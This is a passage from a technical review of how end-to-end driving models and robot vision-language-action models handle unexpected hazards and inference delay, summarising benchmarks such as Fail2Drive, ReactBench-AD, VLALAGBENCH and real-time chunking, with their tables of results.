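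Results for individual scenarios are also rough, because some classes have only a few routes and CARLA runs are not fully repeatable. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same seed, the driving score was either 53.7 or 32.2.

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based driver PDMLite-F2D to solve these very scenarios, so its high score does not show that hand-written rules handle surprises better. Bulat and colleagues tested the driver on an obstacle outside that set, a vending machine placed about half a metre into the lane. It hit the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass.

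### Further training on the model's own mistakes

If the models fail because their training data lacks such situations, more suitable data should help. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by training SimLingo further with a variant of DAgger, a method that collects expert labels for states the learner reaches. This further training did not use Fail2Drive's scenarios.

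SimLingo drove CARLA's public training routes in two rounds of data collection. In one, an expert driver with access to simulator data took over after a collision or traffic violation. The dataset included the two seconds before the takeover, labelled with the path and speed the expert would have chosen. In the other, the expert took over before a crash, when a short forecast showed that braking alone would no longer prevent it. Zhong and colleagues then trained the model on about 51,000 of these samples, mixed with some of its original data.

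The usual expert, PDM-Lite, follows a fixed route and responds to moving hazards mainly by braking. In about 30% of the moments before a collision, the forecast showed that its plan would still end in one. Zhong and colleagues therefore let their expert also try paths shifted sideways by up to three metres. They had it consider only road users within SimLingo's field of view.

This expert drove less well than PDM-Lite, with a success rate of 81.8% on Bench2Drive against 92.3%, but SimLingo improved more when trained with it. SimLingo's success rate rose from 66.4% to 73.5% with the new method, but only to 66.7% with a conventional version of DAgger that used PDM-Lite. This fits the earlier finding that imitation works less well when a model cannot reproduce what its expert does, such as reacting to a car outside the model's view.

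On Fail2Drive's altered routes, the success rate rose from 55% to 66%, while on the ordinary routes it barely changed, from 79.3% to 80.0%. The gap between the two shrank from 24 to 14 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues also replaced SimLingo's language model, which may have contributed to the gain. But the replacement had made little difference on Bench2Drive, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

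| Category | SimLingo, harmonic mean on altered routes | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Slowing or stopping | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| Distractions to ignore | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The largest gain was on fully blocked roads, where the models had been weakest. The new model succeeded on 80% of them, even though the additional training routes include no such scenario. It had apparently learned a more general tendency to slow down when the way ahead is not clear.

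Despite the improvement elsewhere, success was still only 20% at the wall and 30% with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane. The model also became worse at ignoring distractions. With a construction site beside the road, it succeeded on only 60% of the altered routes, compared with 100% of the matching ordinary ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect it had become too cautious around construction sites and sometimes ran out of time.

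### Results from autumn 2026

Newer driving models score higher on Fail2Drive, but the relative gap between ordinary and altered routes has not closed. BridgeDrive succeeds on 95% of the ordinary routes and 75% of the altered ones, a relative drop of about a fifth, which is close to the average for the original seven models.

| System | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change | Reported by |
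|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | −17.5% | Zhong and colleagues |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.5% | *AutoAgent0* |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.2% | *AutoAgent0* |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | *AutoAgent0* |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10.5% | *AutoAgent0* |

Giving a model more paths to choose from can improve it without retraining. In *Expand-and-Prune*, Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026) did this for BridgeDrive by adding the best candidate paths from the previous moment. They report that the gains on Fail2Drive were largest on the altered routes.

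In AutoAgent0, if the rules reject every path that the driving model proposes, a general vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, reversing or going around the obstacle. The rules then check that manoeuvre before the car carries it out. Each recovery decision takes on the order of seconds, which is too long for many hazards on a real road. For the Fail2Drive tests, the developers also trained additional detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles.

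*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its system adds programmed skills for merging, yielding and passing obstacles to an unchanged driving model. For example, a skill may control the speed while the model continues to steer. With this system, BridgeDrive succeeded on 94% of the altered routes and SimLingo on 89%. SimLingo also used a separate camera and LiDAR perception module, so these results are for a hybrid system, not an end-to-end model that has learned to handle surprises.

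Huang and colleagues also used 68 of the 200 routes to develop and check the system. They kept the driving models' weights fixed but tuned the code on those routes, which makes the headline scores a less independent test. Two other results suggest that the gains are mostly real. On the 132 routes not used in development, the system raised the success rate of a model called AutoMoT from 68.9% to 94.7%. An earlier version, frozen before any work on Fail2Drive began, raised AutoMoT's success rate over all 200 routes from 64% to 82%. The final version raised it to 89%.

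## Whether driving models brake for a hazard that suddenly blocks the path

Fail2Drive does not isolate the effect of time pressure, and its images come from a simulator. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on real scenes with very little time to respond. They inserted a pedestrian or a car into recorded camera images, between half a second and two seconds ahead of the vehicle, and checked how each model's plan changed. Pedestrians and cars are common in driving data, but moments that call for hard braking are rare because human drivers usually slow down early enough to avoid them.

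### Inserting the hazard

The benchmark uses 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used collection of recorded drives for testing planners, and 1,045 from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset released by NVIDIA. The vehicle is travelling at 5 to 40 km/h in every scene.

Each recording includes the path the human driver then took. Theodoridis and colleagues find the point on this path that the front bumper reached after a look-ahead time τ of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. They place a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at that point, or have a crossing pedestrian walk towards the path at 1.4 m/s and reach the point after τ seconds. If the vehicle kept driving as the human did, it would hit the object.

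Software then draws the object into each relevant camera view and all the earlier frames that the model receives. It changes only the pixels that the object and its shadow cover, and hides any part that should be behind something nearer. Because the original and edited scenes otherwise match and the model uses the same random seed for both, any difference between its plans comes from the object.

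How hard the vehicle has to brake depends on τ, the time it would take to reach the object at a steady speed v. Stopping within that distance, vτ, takes a constant deceleration of v/(2τ). At 30 km/h, that is about 2 m/s² with two seconds' warning, which is ordinary braking, and 4 m/s² with one second. With half a second it is 8.3 m/s², roughly the limit for a car on a dry road.

### Scoring the reaction

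A plan counts as safe if following it for four seconds causes no collision for which the vehicle is at fault. On NAVSIM scenes, which come with maps, the plan must also stay on the drivable area. The edit effect is the difference between two percentages:

edit effect = safe plans with the object in view − safe plans without it in view

The benchmark scores both sets of plans in the edited scene, so the plans made without the object in view show how the model would have scored if it had ignored the hazard.

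Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model, writes a sentence of reasoning before it plans a path. With a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead in the PhysicalAI-AV scenes, 37.99% of its plans were safe. Of the plans it made without the pedestrian in view, 2.30% happened to be safe, presumably because the model sometimes planned to drive more slowly or along a different line than the human driver. The edit effect is the difference, 35.69 percentage points. This is the best case in the benchmark, but 62.01% of the plans made with the pedestrian in view were still unsafe.

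Two other measures detect weaker reactions. The change in contact speed covers only scenes in which both plans end in a collision, so it captures braking that came too late to prevent one. In the example, the average contact speed fell from 21.31 to 12.52 km/h. The trajectory invariance rate is the percentage of scenes in which the two plans barely differ, meaning the average distance between corresponding points is below a chosen threshold.

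### How six models reacted

The table gives the edit effect, in percentage points, with two seconds' warning. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, and the other four are vision-language-action models.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | +35.12 | +35.69 | +25.65 |
| Alpamayo 2 | PhysicalAI-AV | +34.07 | +15.89 | +25.17 |
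| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.71 | +17.63 | +28.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.36 | +12.33 | +22.43 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.90 | +0.96 | +3.26 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.40 | +0.40 | +1.89 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +0.09 | +2.08 | +5.61 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.22 | +0.71 | +2.26 |

The four models trained on NAVSIM hardly reacted to the hazards. When they collided, they had reduced the contact speed by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than five centimetres on average. Training on video prediction gave the world-action models little advantage, though DriveWAM did slightly better with cars.

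The Alpamayo models did much better, especially on PhysicalAI-AV, which is close to their training data. On NAVSIM they ran without some of their usual cameras and with frames five times as far apart, so unfamiliar input partly explains their lower scores there.

Reactions shrank quickly as the warning got shorter. For Alpamayo 1.5 and the standing pedestrian on PhysicalAI-AV, the edit effect was 35.69 points at two seconds, 21.63 at 1.5 seconds, 5.07 at one second and 0.19 at half a second. At half a second, even full braking could not have prevented 31% of these collisions. At one second or more, it could have prevented all of them, ignoring the time the model needs to compute its plan, so physical limits don't explain the poor result at one second. The speed claim is still unresolved, because the benchmark has no familiar emergencies to compare with these at each look-ahead time.

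The inserted figures are not fully photorealistic, so the models might have treated them as visual noise. Two checks make this unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. First, a standard object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects that were visible in the front camera. Second, Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 unedited images with a real vehicle standing 5 to 15 metres ahead and changed only the speed data given to the model, so that the car appeared to be approaching too fast. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plans when a collision was one second or less away. At one and a half seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although a deceleration of 3 m/s² would have been enough.

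### Other edits to real scenes

Two studies from September 2026 reached similar results with different edits. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from real images instead of adding them. They tested six models, including AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1.5 and three planners without a language model. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Restoring the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

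Most of these cases use artificial speeds of 4 or 8 m/s because the recorded cars were often standing still. For models that receive several frames, these speeds contradict the images. However, a comparison at the recorded speeds supports the same conclusion. Making the images look like night moved every model's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues also found that a model can avoid collisions without reacting to anyone. DiffusionDrive seldom hit the pedestrian, mainly because it planned to cover only half the distance that the human driver did.

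Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, covered a wider range of hazards. They used an image-editing model to add 21 kinds, including blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces, to scenes from nuScenes, another set of real recordings. A scene could be edited more than once, and 3,181 edited versions passed the quality checks. Across seven planners, 78% to 92% of plans entered the hazard region. The plans shifted by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average after the edit, but this was seldom enough to avoid the hazard. These percentages do not measure the effect of the edits, because Luo and colleagues did not subtract the plans that would have been safe anyway.

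### From written reasoning to the planned path

The Alpamayo models' written reasoning can be used to check whether they missed the hazard. They usually detected pedestrians. In the vast majority of the edited PhysicalAI-AV scenes, the text mentioned the pedestrian and changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, but most of the planned paths still did not include enough braking.

Part of this gap arises because a plan can follow the instruction "slow down" without slowing enough to avoid hitting someone. In their written output, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 identified a pedestrian standing in the lane about equally often, in 60% and 56% of the scenes with one. By the last half-second of the plan, however, Alpamayo 1.5's planned speed was 13.0 km/h lower than in its original plan, while Alpamayo 2's was only 7.7 km/h lower.

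When the inserted car was stationary, by contrast, the models usually failed to recognise that it was. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of scenes and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. The text Alpamayo 1.5 generated was most often about keeping a distance, as if the car were moving with the traffic.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested how much the text influences the path by swapping the text between the two scenes of a pair. In one condition, the model received the original images with the reasoning it had written for the edited scene, so the text described a pedestrian who was not in the images. In the other, it received the edited images with the reasoning for the empty road. Showing the object in the images improved safety more than describing it in the text. When the object was in the images, the matching text made the plans safer still.

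The researchers then replaced the model's own text with an order to come to a full stop immediately because of the pedestrian or car ahead. With two seconds' warning, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, none of the replacement texts changed the share by more than 2.6 points. An order to stop immediately leaves no doubt about how hard to brake, so vague wording can't fully explain the collisions.

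The link between text and path is weak in ordinary driving too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four models to call for a different manoeuvre. Even the most effective rewrite moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only about a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did. In 155 scenes where the model wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71, no better than chance. Bends in the road may explain some mismatches, because a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset. But deleting AutoVLA's text usually moved its path more than changing the text's meaning did, so a match between text and path does not prove that the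 text determines the path.

### When the model can plan again

All these results are open-loop. In closed loop, the car plans again as it gets closer to the obstacle, so a weak first reaction might grow stronger. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* tests this for Alpamayo 1.5 in a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of real drives. In the simulation, a car that was already ahead in the recording stops instead of driving on. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid this car, it slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13 of them.

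The study also compared matched CARLA scenes with and without an obstacle. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image data, almost without error, whether the obstacle was there, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The presence of this information does not mean the model uses it, and the plans depended much more on the car's recent motion. Removing the record of that motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The model had largely learned the shortcut of continuing at its current speed.

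Another experiment leaves the model's weights unchanged but penalizes paths that go past a safe stopping point as the model generates them. When the stopped car's exact position was supplied from outside the model, collisions in the same 24 scenes fell from 13 to zero, so the model can produce a path that brakes in time. Deciding when to apply the penalty is harder, because in the reconstructed real scenes an automatic trigger based on the model's own image data could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

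Models without written reasoning can fail in the same way. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic collision scenarios. The planner detected the other vehicle but still crashed in 27.8% of runs. It missed the vehicle and crashed in another 1.2%, so better detection alone could have prevented few of the crashes. A vehicle counted as detected if it was found in at least half of the observations at 5 to 35 metres, which doesn't guarantee a good estimate of where it was heading.

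### Higher scores and weaker reactions

ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each stage of its training. Theodoridis and colleagues compared these versions at speeds below 20 km/h with two seconds' warning.

| Training stage of ReCogDrive | Standard NAVSIM score | Edit effect, standing pedestrian | Edit effect, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
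| Imitation of human drivers | 86.5 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.62 | +3.29 |

Each stage raised the standard score and weakened the reactions. Imitation may not be the only reason for the largest drop, because the first two versions also produce their paths in different ways. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on SimWAM, raising its score from 90.3 to 91.9 while reducing its edit effect for cars from 6.13 to 4.14 points.

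The way the score works suggests why. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula, in which every term lies between 0 and 1 and the result is usually multiplied by 100:

score = no collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

An at-fault collision normally reduces the score to zero, so the formula penalizes a failure to brake. But few NAVSIM scenes require an emergency stop, so a model that never makes one loses very few points and can gain more by driving farther. The model also plans only once per scene, from recorded images, which is why *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original version of NAVSIM as essentially open-loop.

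### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues tried to teach emergency braking to the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. Even with 32 candidate plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe plan that this training would have reinforced.

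They therefore constructed the correct paths themselves. Each target path follows the human driver's route but slows at a constant rate and stops one metre before the object. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with 10 metres to its stopping point has to decelerate at 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 m/s². No target path requires braking harder than 8 m/s².

The training data contained 11,742 hazardous samples and as many harmless ones, in which the same kinds of object were off to the side and the model should keep driving. The harmless samples stop the model from learning to brake whenever it detects image editing. Unedited scenes made up another third of the training data. Training took 276 steps and changed only the part of the model that outputs the path.

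| Test of ReCogDrive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect, pedestrians and cars | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Edit effect, animals absent from the added training | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Standard NAVSIM score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

These are averages over all four look-ahead times. On the original scenes, the retrained model planned at least 20% less distance than before in only 0.9% of cases, so it had not simply learned to drive slowly. The result with real vehicles is especially useful because those images contain no inserted objects.

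Such a large gain from such short training suggests that the model had lacked examples of how to react to a blocked path, rather than the ability to react. The part of the model that processes images stayed unchanged, so it must already have carried some information about whether the path was blocked. This explanation may not hold for other models or other kinds of hazard.

The edit effect of 41.4 points suggests that well over half of the repaired model's plans were still unsafe, because plans made without the object in view are almost never safe. Only about 6% of the scenes involve a collision that no braking could prevent. Every target teaches braking along the original route rather than steering around an obstacle. The benchmark also hardly measures how sudden braking affects following traffic, because it doesn't hold the vehicle responsible for being hit from behind.

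### Similar repairs in closed loop

The 41.4-point gain is an open-loop result, and such gains do not always carry over to driving. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 generated near-collisions, each paired with a path that avoids the crash. In closed-loop tests on NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop tests. One difference is that SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths, to which Theocharous and colleagues had added evasive ones.

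*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a closed-loop result for ReCogDrive from before the repair. The version trained by imitation succeeded in 29.4% of the 280 safety-relevant events in *NavSafe-∞*, which were reconstructed from real drives. It is uncertain how far the new braking behaviour would raise that figure.

Seyam and colleagues improved closed-loop performance by training each planner on only 50 generated scenes, mixed with ordinary driving. They searched for situations in which that planner was likely to crash and discarded those in which a crash was unavoidable. Collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. When they trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes designed for SparseDrive instead, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 points rather than 18.3. The examples a planner is missing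 therefore depend partly on the planner, and training on a general collection of emergencies may reduce collisions much less than training on scenes built around the planner's own failures.

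## What happens while the model is still computing

A car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres while its driving model spends 200 milliseconds computing a plan. With one second's warning of a stationary obstacle, that delay raises the braking needed to stop in time from about 4 to 5.2 m/s².

Inference latency harms a controller in two ways. The scene keeps changing after the camera captures it, so the controller acts on outdated observations. A robot that has used up its planned actions also has to pause until new ones are ready. A moving car cannot pause, so it usually keeps applying its last steering, throttle and brake commands.

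Many simulators hide both problems by pausing the simulation until the model has finished computing. LIBERO does this, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAVEL*, so a model that needed a minute for each chunk of actions would get the same score as a fast one. CARLA's synchronous mode also waits for the controller. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a modified version in which the car keeps following its previous commands while the model computes.

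In a similar CARLA test, *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score on Bench2Drive of 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 milliseconds and 11.3 with one second. The model's weights were the same each time. With the one-second delay, the model's success rate was below 1%.

*DrivingBench* (2026) tests general-purpose models on a real Toyota Corolla. The car keeps moving while the model computes, as long as a motion command is running. OpenAI's Astra was the fastest model, with a median of 4.9 seconds between its previous tool call and a new motion command. The car typically drove about four metres between capturing the latest image Astra had received and accepting the new command.

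### Three schedules for computing and moving

The action chunk size K is the number of actions the model predicts in one run. The execution horizon H is how many of those actions the robot carries out before it switches to a new chunk. L is the inference latency, measured in control steps.

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out H actions, holds still for L steps while the model computes the next chunk, and then starts that chunk from its first action.

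In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. The lazy version starts computing when L actions remain, so the new chunk is ready just as they run out. By then, the time for the new chunk's first L actions has passed, so the robot skips them. The continuous version starts a new computation as soon as the previous one ends, and the robot switches chunks every L steps.

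Staleness is the average time between capturing an image and carrying out an action based on it. In control steps, it is

- L + (H − 1)/2 for synchronous and lazy execution
- L + (L − 1)/2, or (3L − 1)/2, for continuous execution

Suppose a robot carries out 20 actions a second, so each step lasts 50 milliseconds. Its latency is 100 milliseconds (L = 2) and its execution horizon is 5. In synchronous execution, the camera captures an image at time zero and the arm holds still until 100 milliseconds. The five actions then start at 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds. Their average age is 200 milliseconds, or four steps, which matches 2 + (5 − 1)/2. At 350 milliseconds, the camera captures the next image and the arm stops again.

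| Execution mode | Average staleness | Time spent standing still | Computations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 200 ms | 29% | 2.9 |
| Lazy asynchronous | 200 ms | None | 4 |
| Continuous asynchronous | 125 ms | None | 10 |

Lazy execution removes the pauses without making the observations any fresher, so comparing it with synchronous execution isolates the effect of the pauses.

### What a tenth of a second costs

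Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALAGBENCH*, measured these effects with controlled delays. They chose four LIBERO tasks that current models almost always complete when nothing moves. They then made the target move at a constant speed around a closed, roughly elliptical path:

- release: drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket
- set-down: place a bowl on a moving plate
- grasping: pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet and put it on a stationary plate
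- articulated manipulation: pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet

The experiments covered three VLA models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, at target speeds from 0.001 to 0.2 m/s. The robot took 20 actions a second with an execution horizon of 5. Delays ranged from zero to 250 milliseconds, and each success rate comes from 200 runs. Pauses did not count towards the limit on a run's length, so a slow model did not fail merely because it ran out of time.

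When π0.5 ran with synchronous execution and the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced set-down success from 71.5% to 40.5%, but grasping success only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target was nearly still, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed success by only a few percentage points.

Set-down suffers so much because the centre of the bowl has to end up within 3 cm of the centre of the plate. At 0.1 m/s, the plate moves 2 cm during a delay of 200 milliseconds, so an arm that aims perfectly at the plate's old position is already off by two-thirds of the tolerance. The basket in the release task has an opening 12.2 cm wide, so the same 2 cm matters much less.

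The pauses affect release more. With a 200-millisecond delay, they reduced π0.5's average speed as it approached the basket by 34%, and the arm fell behind. They also stopped the gripper from keeping up with the moving drawer.

### Delay acts like a faster target

Wen and colleagues found that they could predict the effect of a delay by treating it as an increase in the target's speed. Let S₀(v) be the success rate at target speed v under synchronous execution without delay. With a delay, the success rate is approximately

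S(v) ≈ S₀(λv), where λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + bI/H

Here s is the staleness with the delay, s₀ is the staleness without it, and I is the number of steps the robot stands still per chunk. The coefficients a and b measure sensitivity to stale observations and to pauses. Wen and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each model and task.

For π0.5 on set-down, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the staleness from two steps to four and adds a two-step pause for every five actions. So λ = 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 1.46, and a plate moving at 0.1 m/s becomes about as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s without delay. For grasping, the same calculation gives λ = 1.26. For the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so pauses account for nearly all of the loss.

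To test the rule, Wen and colleagues fitted it to results at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds and predicted success at 50, 150 and 250. The root-mean-square error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Random variation between runs would produce an error of about 4 points even if the rule were exactly right. The rule works poorly for GR00T, where the fitted value of a for set-down is −1.00, which would imply that stale images help.

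The rule can also help engineers choose a schedule for their hardware. When the plate moved at 0.075 m/s, π0.5 with the best schedule for each latency succeeded in 95.0% of runs at the latency of a nearby server and 41.5% at the latency of a slow cloud connection. Network delay also affects remote human drivers.

### What asynchronous execution restores

Removing the pauses restores most of the lost success on some tasks. On the release task at 0.1 m/s and 200 milliseconds, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57.0% to 92.0%. Staleness was the same in both modes, so the gain came from keeping the arm moving. GR00T improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%.

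Fresher observations matter more for tasks that need precision. On set-down at 0.125 m/s, π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs with continuous execution and a 50-millisecond delay, compared with 51.5% with synchronous execution and no delay. Continuous execution can do better despite the delay because its observations are 50 milliseconds old on average. Synchronous execution carries out five actions from one image, so its observations average 100 milliseconds old even when computing takes no time.

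The advantage of asynchronous execution disappears as the delay grows. At 200 milliseconds, neither asynchronous mode consistently restored success on set-down or grasping. At 250 milliseconds, asynchronous execution reduced release success from 93.0% to 76.0% even with a nearly stationary basket, while synchronous execution still achieved 91.0%. After the first chunk, the asynchronous robot skipped the first five actions of each chunk and carried out the next five, which the model had to predict further ahead.

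A small test on a real robot arm supports this. MolmoAct2 never failed with stationary targets. When it had to drop a small bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, with a delay of 267 milliseconds, it succeeded in two of five runs with synchronous execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution.

### A model built for moving objects

In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a small model (0.4 billion parameters) specifically for moving objects. It uses continuous execution and discards actions whose time has passed. Their benchmark, Dynamic Object Manipulation (DOM), has objects moving at up to 1 m/s and keeps the simulation running while the model computes. DynamicVLA succeeded in 47.1% of trials. None of the nine other methods, which they trained on the same data, exceeded 13.6%.

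Tests of its components show how much the schedule contributes:

| Version of DynamicVLA | Success on DOM |
|---|---|
| Neither continuous execution nor discarding | 30.3% |
| Discarding only | 36.1% |
| Continuous execution only | 39.7% |
| Both | 47.1% |
| Both, with a slower image encoder | 28.9% |

Even without either feature, the model did more than twice as well as the best competitor, so much of its lead comes from the model or its training rather than the schedule. The slower encoder raised the computation time per chunk from 0.226 to 0.523 seconds. A chunk covers only 0.8 seconds, so less than 0.3 seconds of usable actions remained after each computation, too little to keep the robot moving until the next chunk was ready. But changing the encoder also changes what the model extracts from images, so latency may not explain the whole drop.

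These scores also depend on the test setup. When Chen, Yu and colleagues ran DOM on their own computers, DynamicVLA's method scored 35.5%. Their alternative, RAVEL, started from the same trained model and scored 44.1%. RAVEL keeps a queue of partly computed actions, so the next action needs only one more processing step. Adding a fast route for current camera images raised the score to 46.9%.

DynamicVLA succeeded in 60.5% of trials that tested its reactions to objects moving at different speeds, but in 38.5% when the motion changed abruptly and 26.5% under disturbances such as pushes or sensor noise. It succeeded in 65.0% of trials with kinds of motion absent from its training. These trials differ in more than the type of motion, but they suggest that an event that disrupts a movement already under way is harder to handle than an unfamiliar pattern of motion.

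### Real-time chunking

Asynchronous execution can cause a jerk when the robot switches chunks. Suppose the current chunk moves the gripper over an obstacle, while the next one, based on a newer image, moves it underneath. If the robot switches halfway, it makes a sudden movement that was in neither plan. Averaging the two plans could send the gripper into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, address this with a method called real-time chunking. It works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps, and it requires no retraining:

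1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, the system estimates from recent delays how many steps L the next computation will take.
2. It treats the next L actions of the current chunk as fixed, because the robot will carry them out before the new chunk is ready.
3. At each refinement step, it pushes the start of the new chunk to match those fixed actions. It also pushes later actions towards the old plan, but less and less strongly.
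4. It leaves the actions beyond the end of the old chunk free.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot enters it just after the fixed part.

With a chunk of 50 actions, a latency of 6 steps and an execution horizon of 25, the first 6 actions are fixed, the next 19 are partly tied to the old plan, and the last 25 are free. Image inpainting uses the same principle when software fills in a missing area to fit the rest of the picture.

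Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. With the method, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the rate at which the robot completed tasks. With synchronous execution, the rate fell steadily as the delay grew. With two methods that averaged overlapping chunks, the robot shook so much under the added delay that it triggered its protective stop.

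The method raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds in these tests. Chen (2026) found in *Same Path, Less Time* that it multiplied inference time by about 1.8 in a separate implementation.

Real-time chunking makes a new plan fit the old one, but the observation behind the new plan is just as old. In the six real-world tasks used to test it, the objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them. In 12 simulated tasks with fast movements such as throwing and catching, the method handled delay better than the alternatives. On DOM, however, DynamicVLA's success rate was 39.8% with real-time chunking and 39.7% with simple chunk switching. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that real-time chunking and related methods perform substantially worse at high latency.

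The smoothness may be a disadvantage in an emergency. If someone moves a cup just after the camera captures an image, the fixed actions still follow the old plan. The next chunk can account for the cup's new position, but the method pulls its early actions towards the old plan, which is now wrong.

### Failures that remain without delay

Some failures with moving targets happen even without delay. In tests by Wen and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in at least 93% of runs with nearly stationary targets and no delay. When the targets moved at 0.2 m/s, still with no delay, it succeeded in 5% to 46% of runs, depending on the task.

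One reason is that π0.5 moves its hand at a nearly constant speed, however fast the target is moving. It learned from demonstrations in which the objects stood still. Asynchronous execution stops pauses from slowing the arm further, but it doesn't teach the model to speed up.

Some models also fail because the target starts in an unfamiliar place. All three models succeeded about 97% of the time on LIBERO's original layouts. When the plate started elsewhere on its path and barely moved, the success rate for setting down the bowl with no delay was 93.5% for π0.5, 74.0% for MolmoAct2 and 56.0% for GR00T. MolmoAct2 often left the bowl on the rim of the plate and stopped. Its success rate rose to 100% at 0.025 m/s because the moving plate dragged the bowl onto itself.

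*Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) provides more evidence that speeding up the computation is not enough. Its benchmark, ReflexBench, has six tasks, including picking objects from a conveyor belt, catching a ball and inserting a peg into a rotating socket. The simulated world keeps moving while the model computes, and researchers can set the delay. With the small model SmolVLA, asynchronous execution was worse than synchronous execution when the model ran infrequently, and better when it ran often.

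They also built a model, ReflexVLA, in stages. On the conveyor-belt task, the starting model succeeded in 36.8% of runs. Training it to predict features of upcoming camera images raised success to 62.8% with almost no change in latency. Combining two successive camera frames raised it to 71.7%, although latency increased from 83 to 125 milliseconds. Cutting latency to 65 milliseconds then added only 2.1 points, which is within the variation between repeated tests. On this task, anticipating motion therefore mattered much more than computing faster, at least over this range of delays.

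ReflexVLA averaged 50.4% across the six tasks, but no model caught the ball in more than 7.3% of runs.

### When a moving target changes course

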